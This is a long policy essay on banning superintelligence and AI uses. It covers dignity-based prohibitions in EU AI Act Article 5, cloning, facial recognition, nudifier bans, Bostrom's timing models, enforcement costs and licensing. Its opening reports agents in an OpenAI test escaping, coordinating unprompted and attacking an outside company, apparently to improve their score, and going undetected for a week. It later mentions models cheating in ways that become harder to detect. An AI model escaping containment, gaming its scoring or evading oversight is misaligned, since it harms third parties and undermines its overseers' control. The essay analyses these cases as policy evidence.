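For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped. The agents also coordinated on a large scale without anyone arranging it. In the terms of weapons law, OpenAI could not limit the effects of its test to the intended target, and an outside company was harmed. The agents were apparently trying to get a better score, or to learn more about how they were scored, and agents can do harm this way without any hostility towards people.

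The incident is much weaker evidence that people would lose control permanently. OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew about them. The test also called for hacking, so the agents' willingness to break into a computer came partly from the task. They departed from the task in whose computer they targeted. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but this does not show that they thought it was wrong.

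Someone who thinks AI systems can be controlled can treat the July incident as a containment failure that engineers can learn from, like a laboratory leak. That reading is fair, because the agents were weak enough for people to investigate them afterwards. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might do more damage in nine undetected days and leave less evidence. The incident would have been much closer to what Browne fears if the agents had hidden from OpenAI's investigators or copied themselves elsewhere to keep running.

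## Civilian uses held to violate rights or dignity

Engineers could in principle answer most objections to dangerous AI by learning to contain and control it. Some objections to civilian uses would remain, because they are objections to the use itself. If a man uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, making the app more reliable would not answer her objection.

### Acts that no safety test could make acceptable

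Suppose a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom. No one else ever sees the recordings, and she never learns of the camera. She suffers no harm she could notice, yet almost everyone would say he wronged her. The wrong was in watching her, so storing the recordings more securely would not have prevented it.

Deontologists are philosophers who think that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The best known, Immanuel Kant, held that people have dignity, meaning a worth that has no price, and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A customer uses a baker as a means of getting bread, but not merely as a means, because the baker, unlike the tenant, has agreed to the arrangement.

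Someone who judges acts only by their results can still support a law against hidden cameras, because people would feel less secure without such a law. That is a good reason for the law, but it doesn't explain why this landlord wronged this tenant.

Making a technology safe should end a ban based on risk, but not one based on dignity. We can tell which ground an objection rests on by asking whether it would still apply if the technology were perfectly safe and accurate.

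An act can be wrong in itself and still be justified in an emergency. Breaking a promise is usually wrong even if nobody suffers, but most deontologists would break one to save a life. Only a few acts, such as torture, are serious candidates for a rule with no exceptions.

### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. They had made 277 such eggs to get one live lamb. Cloning people this way would probably have led to many miscarriages and sick children, which was reason enough to ban it for the time being.

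Many governments also wanted a reason for a ban that would still hold if cloning techniques improved. In a 1998 protocol to the Oviedo Convention, European states prohibited creating a human being genetically identical to another. They wrote in the preamble that doing so deliberately turns people into instruments and is contrary to human dignity.

Opponents of human cloning argue that people who clone a child choose all of its genes because they want a copy of somebody, perhaps a dead daughter or a great pianist. On this view, the parents treat the child as a product made to a specification and may be disappointed if it turns out differently. Hans Jonas added that a clone would lose a freedom other people have, because everyone would think they already knew how his life would go.

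If cloning is wrong in itself, the wrong must be in the parents' attitude and the control they take over the child, since identical twins share their genes without any loss of dignity. But some ordinary parents also take this kind of control, for example by trying to turn a child into a pianist, and an infertile couple might clone one of themselves and love the child for its own sake. The argument is therefore a better objection to some cloning than a justification for banning all of it.

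The American bioethicist Leon Kass thought people should not wait for a complete argument. In his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, he wrote that disgust is sometimes "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". One of his examples was incest between a father and his adult daughter. Most people are sure this is wrong even if both consent, but they struggle to explain why.

Disgust is a reason to look for a wrong, but legislators should be able to name the wrong before they ban anything. Kass was right that people can know something is wrong before they can say why. But he also argued against in vitro fertilisation in 1971, and millions of people have since been born through it. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

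Other critics think dignity is too vague to justify a ban. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial that "dignity" either means respect for people and their choices, and we should say that instead, or is just a slogan. Her criticism is fair when an opponent of cloning cannot say whom cloning wrongs. It has less force in the landlord's case, because we can say exactly what he did and to whom.

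### The divided UN vote of 2005

Almost no government wanted to allow the cloning of babies, so a UN treaty against it looked achievable. But governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never place it in a womb. Some wanted to ban this too, while others wanted to ban only the cloning of babies.

In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that asked states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. The United Nations press release on the vote records 84 states in favour, 34 against, 37 abstaining and 36 absent.

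Both sides appealed to dignity. Nigeria's representative called human cloning a direct assault on it, while South Korea's said therapeutic cloning would reaffirm it by relieving pain and suffering. Singapore's representative, who voted against the declaration, said states still unanimously wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Their reasons for wanting that ban varied. India, for example, cited doubts about safety, success and usefulness as well as ethics.

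Appealing to dignity could not settle the dispute over therapeutic cloning, because the two sides disagreed about whether an embryo has dignity. Both sides opposed cloning babies, but the danger to the child was already a sufficient reason to ban it. So governments will cite dignity as a ground for a ban, but this precedent doesn't show that they would keep the ban if cloning became safe.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

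The European Union has gone furthest in banning civilian uses of AI on the grounds that they violate rights or dignity. Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. Legislators explained in the text published by the Council of the European Union that these practices contradict fundamental rights and values such as "human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe them as practices that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights".

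artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the article with its latest amendments. The table matches the original eight practices with the main grounds that legislators or the Commission gave for them.

| Prohibited practice | Main ground | What the article still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Autonomy | Manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
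| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Protection of people who are easier to exploit | Exploitation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Dignity, equality and non-discrimination | Fair scores used in a related context |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone | Presumption of innocence | Help for a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
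| Collecting faces indiscriminately for recognition databases | Privacy and fear of mass surveillance | Collecting pictures of particular people |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Unequal power and unreliable science | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Privacy and non-discrimination | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
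| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Privacy and freedom of assembly | Three kinds of police search |

The Commission also rates all eight as "unacceptable risk", the highest of four risk levels. That fits poorly with its claim about their inherent nature, because an act that is wrong in itself is not just a very risky one.

We can separate the two grounds by considering a perfectly safe and accurate system. The first two prohibitions in Article 5 are mainly about harm, because they apply only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricked people into paying slightly too much for a phone contract would probably fall outside them, even though it undermined people's autonomy.

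The case for banning emotion recognition rests only partly on its inaccuracy. The objection that software cannot reliably read feelings from faces would no longer apply if the software became reliable. But an employee would still have little power to refuse it, and it would be harder for her to hide her dislike of her boss. The case for banning crime prediction based on personality depends less on accuracy. Even if the predictions were accurate, police would be treating a man who had done nothing as a suspect because of his personality.

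Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 forbid a practice rather than a kind of system. An employer may not use emotion-reading software on staff, but Article 5 does not stop a shop from using the same software on customers. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the rule on collecting faces does not apply to systems that gather large numbers of them to generate pictures of fictional people. Article 5 is therefore good evidence that legislators will prohibit particular uses of AI to protect rights, but weaker support for a ban on building a system.

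The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. If social scoring is wrong in itself, it is just as wrong when an intelligence agency does it. But the exemption may not be based on a moral view, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

### Police exceptions for live facial recognition

European police may use live facial recognition in public for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

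A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data, according to a recital (one of the law's explanatory paragraphs) that the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. Since police can get permission, this entry is closer to a strict licensing rule than an outright ban.

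One objection to live recognition is that it makes mistakes, which may be more common for some ethnic groups. Suppose police look for one abducted child in a station that 50,000 people pass through in a day. If the software wrongly matches one person in 1,000, it will flag about 50 people that day. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about one person every two days. That nearly removes the objection about mistakes, but the cameras still scan 50,000 people a day who had nothing to do with the crime.

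If scanning people in a crowd is wrong in itself, a good purpose may justify the scan but doesn't make it harmless to them. European law accepts finding an abducted child as a reason to scan a crowd, but not as a reason to threaten a suspect with torture. In 2002 a German police officer had a kidnapper threatened with pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an 11-year-old boy, who was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the threat was inhuman treatment, which no purpose can justify.

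The exceptions imply that live recognition is sometimes permissible, even if it wrongs people. It resembles searching a house, which invades the owner's privacy but is acceptable with a good enough reason. Legislators therefore have to weigh the benefits, and the AI Act requires police to compare the harm they would prevent with the effect on everyone's rights. Campaigners who wanted no exceptions avoided this weighing, but they had to accept that police might fail to find a child whom the cameras would have found.

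### Fake intimate images and child abuse material

The EU added two prohibitions to Article 5 in July 2026, and they apply from 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had not proposed them, and that the Council introduced them in March while Parliament added a similar rule. They cover AI systems that generate or alter two kinds of material:

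1. Realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to the making of the material.
2. Child sexual abuse material, unless national law recognises a defence, as it may for police investigations or safety tests.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes intimate material made without consent as itself sexual violence and abuse. It cites the victim's dignity, autonomy and private life, as well as lasting psychological harm and abuse at scale. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said AI nudifiers strip people's clothes from photographs to "humiliate them, degrade them, and objectify them", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

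The rule on intimate images comes close to treating the making of them as wrong in itself, since it applies even if nobody shares them. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supports the new prohibition because existing rules, such as the EU's law on online platforms, mainly deal with how people spread such pictures. A picture that its maker keeps to himself may never harm the woman in it, but he has still used her body for a purpose she would refuse, which resembles what the landlord did to his tenant.

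The case against entirely synthetic child abuse material is different, because it may depict no real child whose dignity is violated. Legislators argued from its consequences, saying that it may normalise violence against children and make such violence more common. Almost nobody thinks the material has a valuable use to weigh against that harm. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated material of this kind in 2002, partly because no real child was involved in making it.

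These additions come closer than the rest of Article 5 to banning a type of tool, since a company may not sell an app meant for undressing people without their consent. But most AI image generators are general-purpose systems. A company may not put one on the market if the forbidden material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without major technical changes, and the company also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

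Safeguards might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its outputs and acting on reports of misuse. They don't have to be perfect. The regulation accepts measures that match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material. It also lets companies develop the technical ability to make such images. Here is how the rule on adults would apply in some typical cases:

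| Case | May a company sell the system? | May a business use it this way? |
|---|---|---|
| An app for undressing people without their consent | No | No |
| A general image generator without adequate safeguards, used for holiday posters | No | Yes |
| A generator with adequate safeguards, which a user deliberately evades to make a forbidden picture | Yes, if the company corrects known misuse | No |
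| An app for nude pictures of adults, with a reliable way to collect and prove their consent | Yes | Yes, with consent |
| An app for trying on clothes that shows no intimate parts | Yes | Yes |

Undressing apps are therefore banned almost outright, while general-purpose systems face a safety requirement that a careful company can meet. The prohibition also doesn't include all sexualised deepfakes. Tech Policy Press reports that fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had recently drawn attention to the issue. The new rule probably wouldn't apply to those pictures if her intimate parts were covered.

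The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", the person whose use it regulates, also leaves out personal, non-professional activity. So Article 5 probably does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home, though criminal law may. The ban affects him mainly by making the tools harder to get.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the prohibitions through and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5. The concern is reasonable for a rule with such detailed boundaries, but it doesn't affect the ground for the ban.

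### Does this ground reach superintelligence?

The Statement on Superintelligence would allow the technology once there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so it does not treat building superintelligence as wrong in itself. A company that trains a model has not yet violated anyone's rights or dignity in the way that someone who makes a fake nude picture of a woman violates hers.

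The EU's method would also work poorly for superintelligence. Article 5 applies when somebody sells or uses a system, and the AI Act mostly exempts earlier research. A ban that starts then is early enough to stop an undressing app, which harms nobody until somebody uses it, but a superintelligence might escape while its developers were still training or testing it.

Some opponents think it would be wrong to build even a safe and benevolent superintelligence if it replaced human self-government. They argue that adults can judge how to live together, so others owe them a say in the rules they live under. If a superintelligence made the important decisions, people would have no real say. In their view, it would therefore treat people as children, which is an affront to their dignity even if they were richer and healthier.

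This argument has a long history. Kant called a government that cares for its subjects like a father the greatest despotism imaginable. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. People ruled by a superintelligence they could not dismiss would be in much the same position.

The argument is weaker if it claims that merely being surpassed by a machine would degrade us, because chess players did not lose their dignity when computers began to beat them. If dignity depended on superior intelligence, clever people would have more of it than others, which defenders of equal dignity deny.

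The usual reply to the argument from self-government is that people already delegate decisions without giving up their right to govern. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates but can take that power back. Voters could let an AI system run the tax office on the same terms. A superintelligence might also design medicines and leave every political decision to elected governments. On this view, it is wrong to transfer power irrevocably to a very capable system, but not wrong for such a system to exist.

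Opponents can answer that the transfer would happen anyway. A minister who rejected advice that was nearly always right would look negligent, and a country that kept slower human decision-makers might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while officials stopped deciding anything important. This is plausible, but it is an argument from risk because it depends on a prediction about what people would do once they had the technology. A reliable way to keep elected governments in charge would answer it.

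The argument from dignity therefore supports forbidding governments to give any AI system powers that people cannot take back, even if most voters want them to. It supports a ban on building superintelligence only if people could not build one without losing such powers to it, which depends on whether they could control it.

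## What a ban gives up

A ban on superintelligence could give up a great deal, whereas a ban on undressing apps deprives almost nobody of anything worth having. A superintelligence that people could control might cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and perhaps reverse ageing. It might help governments stop an engineered plague or avoid a war, and it might make future generations far richer than people in today's wealthy countries. If these hopes are realistic, a government that enforces a ban will allow the deaths of people it could have saved.

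Nobody could identify the people harmed when a ban prevents useful AI. If a banned system would have cured a woman's cancer in 2035 and she dies of it in 2036, her doctors will record a cancer death, and few people will blame the ban. Some advocates of a ban acknowledge such losses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, concedes that it would forgo beneficial AI, burden industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead in the technology.

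### "Save humanity" and "destroy humanity"

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues, much as Des Browne does, that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He does not weigh the benefits a ban would forgo, and mentions only the "sky-high profitability" that AI executives promise. A 2026 reply replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in his argument, which would then show that no country has an interest in banning a technology that could save everyone.

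The swap exposes a gap, because the mere possibility of an outcome cannot justify either a ban or a race. But the two claims are symmetrical only if humanity faces another threat about as likely to end it as superintelligence is. Cancer and old age kill individuals without ending humanity. A superintelligence would save humanity in the sense that matches Miotti's fear only if it prevented some other extinction, such as one caused by an engineered plague.

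The strength of the reply to Miotti also depends on how long the ban lasts. Suppose other dangers have a 2% chance of ending humanity over the next century, spread evenly, and superintelligence would remove them all. A ten-year ban would then add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. It would be worth having if researchers used that time to reduce the risk from superintelligence itself by more than that. A permanent ban would give up the protection for good, so the reply is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one.

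*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger from superintelligence with the danger the world would face without it. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble. The result depends on the danger without superintelligence, which is about as hard to estimate as the danger from it.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

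Nick Bostrom has written influential papers that support each side. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what seems an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If advanced technology let ten billion people live around an average star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

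He concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should nevertheless put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of a billion-year future, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing all of it. He therefore calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

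That conclusion does not favour a permanent ban. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a permanent ban might do so. He also counts people who never come to exist as a loss. He notes that someone who cares only about actual people would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives.

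### Bostrom's case for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out that balance. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without a medical breakthrough. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". However, Bostrom is describing people who die at different times and are outlived by their children, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are describing everyone dying together and leaving no descendants.

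His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when 1,400(1 − *x*) is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

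A choice between building now and never building leaves out the option of waiting, so Bostrom adds safety research that removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His basic formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of extinction at the start | Research removes 2% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
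| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The waits in the table are longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary when research is fast and is nearly useless when it is very slow.

Bostrom then relaxes some of his assumptions. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he lets extra years count for less as a life gets longer. This makes the best delay longer, but usually not by much. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor makes the best delay shorter, because those people have less to lose and less time to wait.

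He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a very capable system to test. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A ban on development would stop them before they had such a system to test. But his plan requires developers to hold a dangerous system securely while they study it, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they can.

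In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, although many people now alive care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Patients accept larger risks in surgery for much smaller gains, but they are usually already close to death.

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers also objected that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Another objection was that medical research might extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He also said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, and he states in the paper that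 he is not advocating any particular policy. It is therefore a mistake to cite his 97% as a level of risk governments should accept.

### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

The dispute depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a simpler calculation shows. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or 0.77% of about 8.2 billion people. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths, and only people now alive count. In a year's delay, 0.77% of them would die, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points.

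The figure changes greatly with the assumptions:

| What superintelligence would prevent | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | People now alive | 0.77 points |
| Half of deaths | People now alive | 0.38 points |
| A tenth of deaths | People now alive | 0.08 points |
| All deaths | People now alive and 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |

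Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, which counts a future of a billion years, would lower the figure to a ten-millionth of a point.

The table treats every death as equally bad. That is reasonable if superintelligence would restore old people to youth, since an 80-year-old would then lose as many future years by dying as a child would. If it only cured particular diseases, an 80-year-old might gain ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. On that assumption, the first figure falls from 0.77 to about 0.19 points.

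This calculation also shows a weakness in Bostrom's 2026 model. He gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 years left but is more than three times the actual death rate. Most people's risk is low now and will rise later, so his model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, so that the first year of waiting cuts the risk by one percentage point. At Bostrom's death rate, more than 2% of people would die during that year and developers should launch at once, but at the real rate fewer than 1% would die and developers should wait.

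Long delays are harder to justify. If only present lives count and superintelligence would end all deaths, a 20-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 15 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could not justify the delay on those assumptions, even if it eliminated the risk. If superintelligence would prevent only a fifth of deaths, a cut of about three points would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, so their estimate of the risk is high enough to allow either reduction.

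A ban might also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Each generation of leaders eventually grows old and dies, but those in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

Counting future people makes delay much easier to justify, but Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that one prominent argument of this kind would require reducing existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people now alive. They say democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument, and that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth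 about $100,000 a person. He also finds that, in most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified even if future generations count for nothing. His result supports large sacrifices for safety, but a government could make them by funding research instead of imposing a ban.

Some economists give later welfare less weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that if welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no finite gain can compensate for extinction. But if later welfare counts for less, fast economic growth can outweigh even an extinction that is certain to come eventually. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. Discounting may be sensible for comparing investments, but it is hard to see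 why a person's death should matter less because she was born later.

### Golden Rice

Critics of precaution often cite Golden Rice as a case where restriction killed people. In 2000, scientists led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice grains to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that half of them die within a year of going blind. But regulators demanded long safety reviews, and Greenpeace campaigned against the crop. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

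The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop its campaign against the crop. They asked how many poor people must die before we consider this a "crime against humanity".

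Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, replied in 2016 that there was little evidence that activists had caused the delay. Breeders in the Philippines were still struggling to make Golden Rice yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Indian researchers reported in 2017 that breeding one version into a popular variety stunted the plants, because the added DNA had disrupted one of their own genes. The original rice also contained little beta-carotene, and a version with about twenty times as much appeared only in 2005. Supporters answer that strict rules on field trials also slowed the breeding.

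Children could also get vitamin A in other ways. In the Philippines, where health workers give out vitamin A capsules, the share of young children with a deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008. The capsules do not reach everyone, so Golden Rice might still have saved lives, but probably far fewer than the total lost to the deficiency.

The restrictions on Golden Rice probably caused deaths, though nobody can say how many. Estimating the deaths from an AI ban would raise the same problems. A ban causes only the deaths that developers would otherwise have prevented, so it causes none in years when they would have made no progress. The estimate would also have to exclude cures that people could get from less dangerous AI and cures that would never reach the poor.

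Golden Rice is a better precedent against banning a useful technology with small risks than against banning superintelligence. Regulators in several countries have judged the rice safe to eat, and a farmer who disliked the results could stop planting it. The protection that the restrictions gave would therefore not justify even a few thousand avoidable deaths, though a substantial cut in the risk of extinction would.

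### What enforcement would cost

Enforcing a ban would also require inspectors to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are doing. Officials might restrict research papers, or watch scientists who could help a secret project. Bostrom warns that a government might exempt its own military, which would move AI into places with less public oversight and make a coup easier. He also thinks strict worldwide enforcement might lead towards a global totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states.

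In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would add little to their power. They add that nuclear arms treaties did not produce tyranny. Their proposed treaty would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence, so no state could keep the technology for itself.

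A ban need not lead to tyranny, but how intrusive it becomes depends on what inspectors have to find. Few people have ever needed enriched uranium, so governments can control it without searching homes. Police in many countries have searched homes and imprisoned large numbers of people to suppress cannabis, which many people want and can grow in a cupboard. Today the most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes them more like uranium than cannabis.

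That could change. Miotti thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that useful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years, but say humanity need not allow the improvements in chips and algorithms that would make it possible. This would make the ban much broader, because to keep enforcement light, governments would have to hold back chips that people also want for games, weather forecasts and medical research, and forbid some mathematical work that a student could do at home.

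Nuclear controls have restricted speech too. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. The order was a serious limit on the press, though it did not make America a tyranny. A ban on AI algorithms would affect far more researchers, and their work is much harder to separate from ordinary computer science.

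Going without a ban has political dangers too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course creates more. That is plausible, because a dictator with a superintelligence that obeyed him would have far more power than a chip inspector. But nobody has measured either danger, and a ban that lasted decades would give officials more time to abuse it. Courts that can review inspections, and a legislature that must vote to renew the inspectors' powers, would reduce the risk of abuse without removing it.

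### When the costs defeat a ground

The argument from catastrophe concerns what is likely to happen to people, so benefits count directly against it. It no longer supports a ban when a year's delay improves safety by less than the break-even figure, either because the danger is small or because nobody uses the time to reduce it. The worst-case rule also fails if the benefits are large enough, and the argument from irreversibility fails if researchers learn nothing during the delay.

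It is harder to weigh benefits against the loss of control. If the objection is that nobody can direct a company's system, the company cannot answer it by listing cures that depend on somebody directing the system. An uncontrolled superintelligence might happen to be kind, but the company has no right to rely on that. The cures should be discounted to the extent that evidence of control is lacking.

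Benefits cannot replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her life. Bostrom's comparison with surgery therefore leaves open who can consent for the patient. Haggstrom asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Under his rule, the promise of cures could end a ban by persuading enough people to accept the risk. A contractualist, who also weighs a dying person's objection to the ban, might lift it earlier.

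For people not yet born, the length of a ban matters most. Someone born in 2100 would lose little from a ten-year ban, because she could still inherit the cures and the wealth, but a permanent ban would deny her all of them. A permanent ban could be justified for her sake only if the danger never fell far enough to lift it. But if superintelligence would permanently end her generation's power to govern itself, that objection to building it would remain however much wealth it produced.

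The benefits a ban gives up matter least when the banned use violates someone's rights. A man's enjoyment of a fake nude picture of a colleague does not count against her claim to be left alone, and neither do the profits of the company that sold him the app. Only a benefit of comparable moral weight, such as rescuing an abducted child, could count against it. Lost benefits can still be a reason to limit how widely a government applies the ban. Banning every image generator to stop fake nudes would take a useful tool from millions of people who had wronged nobody, and protecting the colleague does not require that.

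## Why ban a whole class, and why not license it instead

A serious objection to a technology does not by itself justify banning it, because a government may be able to license it instead. Around 1960 a sedative called thalidomide, which many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. The harm was permanent, and the children could not consent to the risk. Governments tightened the rules for licensing drugs rather than banning sedatives. In 1998 American regulators licensed thalidomide itself for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

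To justify a ban on a whole class of AI systems, an advocate therefore has to add four claims to the ground they start from:

1. Nobody can tell the safe systems in the class from the unsafe ones in time.
2. Licensing would fail because companies and countries compete.
3. Legislators can define the class.
4. Governments can enforce the ban.

The case for banning superintelligence depends on all four claims, while the case for banning undressing apps depends only on the claims about definition and enforcement, because no test could make that use acceptable.

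### Could a regulator recognise a safe system?

Regulators can license drugs because they have a way to test them. A company gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds or thousands, and stops the trial if too many fall ill. A dangerous drug may kill some volunteers, but the trial protects everyone else.

Nobody has such a test for superintelligence. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the government, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about current safety techniques, warning that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute also found that what it calls cheating, when a model breaks the rules of its task or goes beyond its scope, could become harder to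 detect as models become more capable (Mondaq, 2026). If so, tests would be least reliable for the most capable systems, which most need testing.

A supporter of licensing can reply that a regulator without a good test should refuse every application. Until somebody found a test, this would have the same effect as a conditional ban. But officials would have to refuse each application separately, under pressure from the applicants.

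Licensing can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. American officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification while the company was hurrying to sell the plane against a new Airbus. The plane's flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had fixed it. Licensing still works well for aircraft, partly because people can learn from a crash and correct the mistake, but they might not get that chance with a superintelligence.

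Regulators also tend to license finished products, and a licence at that stage would come too late if a system escaped during training. A government could require a licence before training starts, but its officials would then have to judge a system that did not exist yet.

The claim that nobody can recognise a safe superintelligence in time is well supported at present. But it depends on what people know now, so it supports a ban only until a reliable test exists.

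### How the American and British bills define superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

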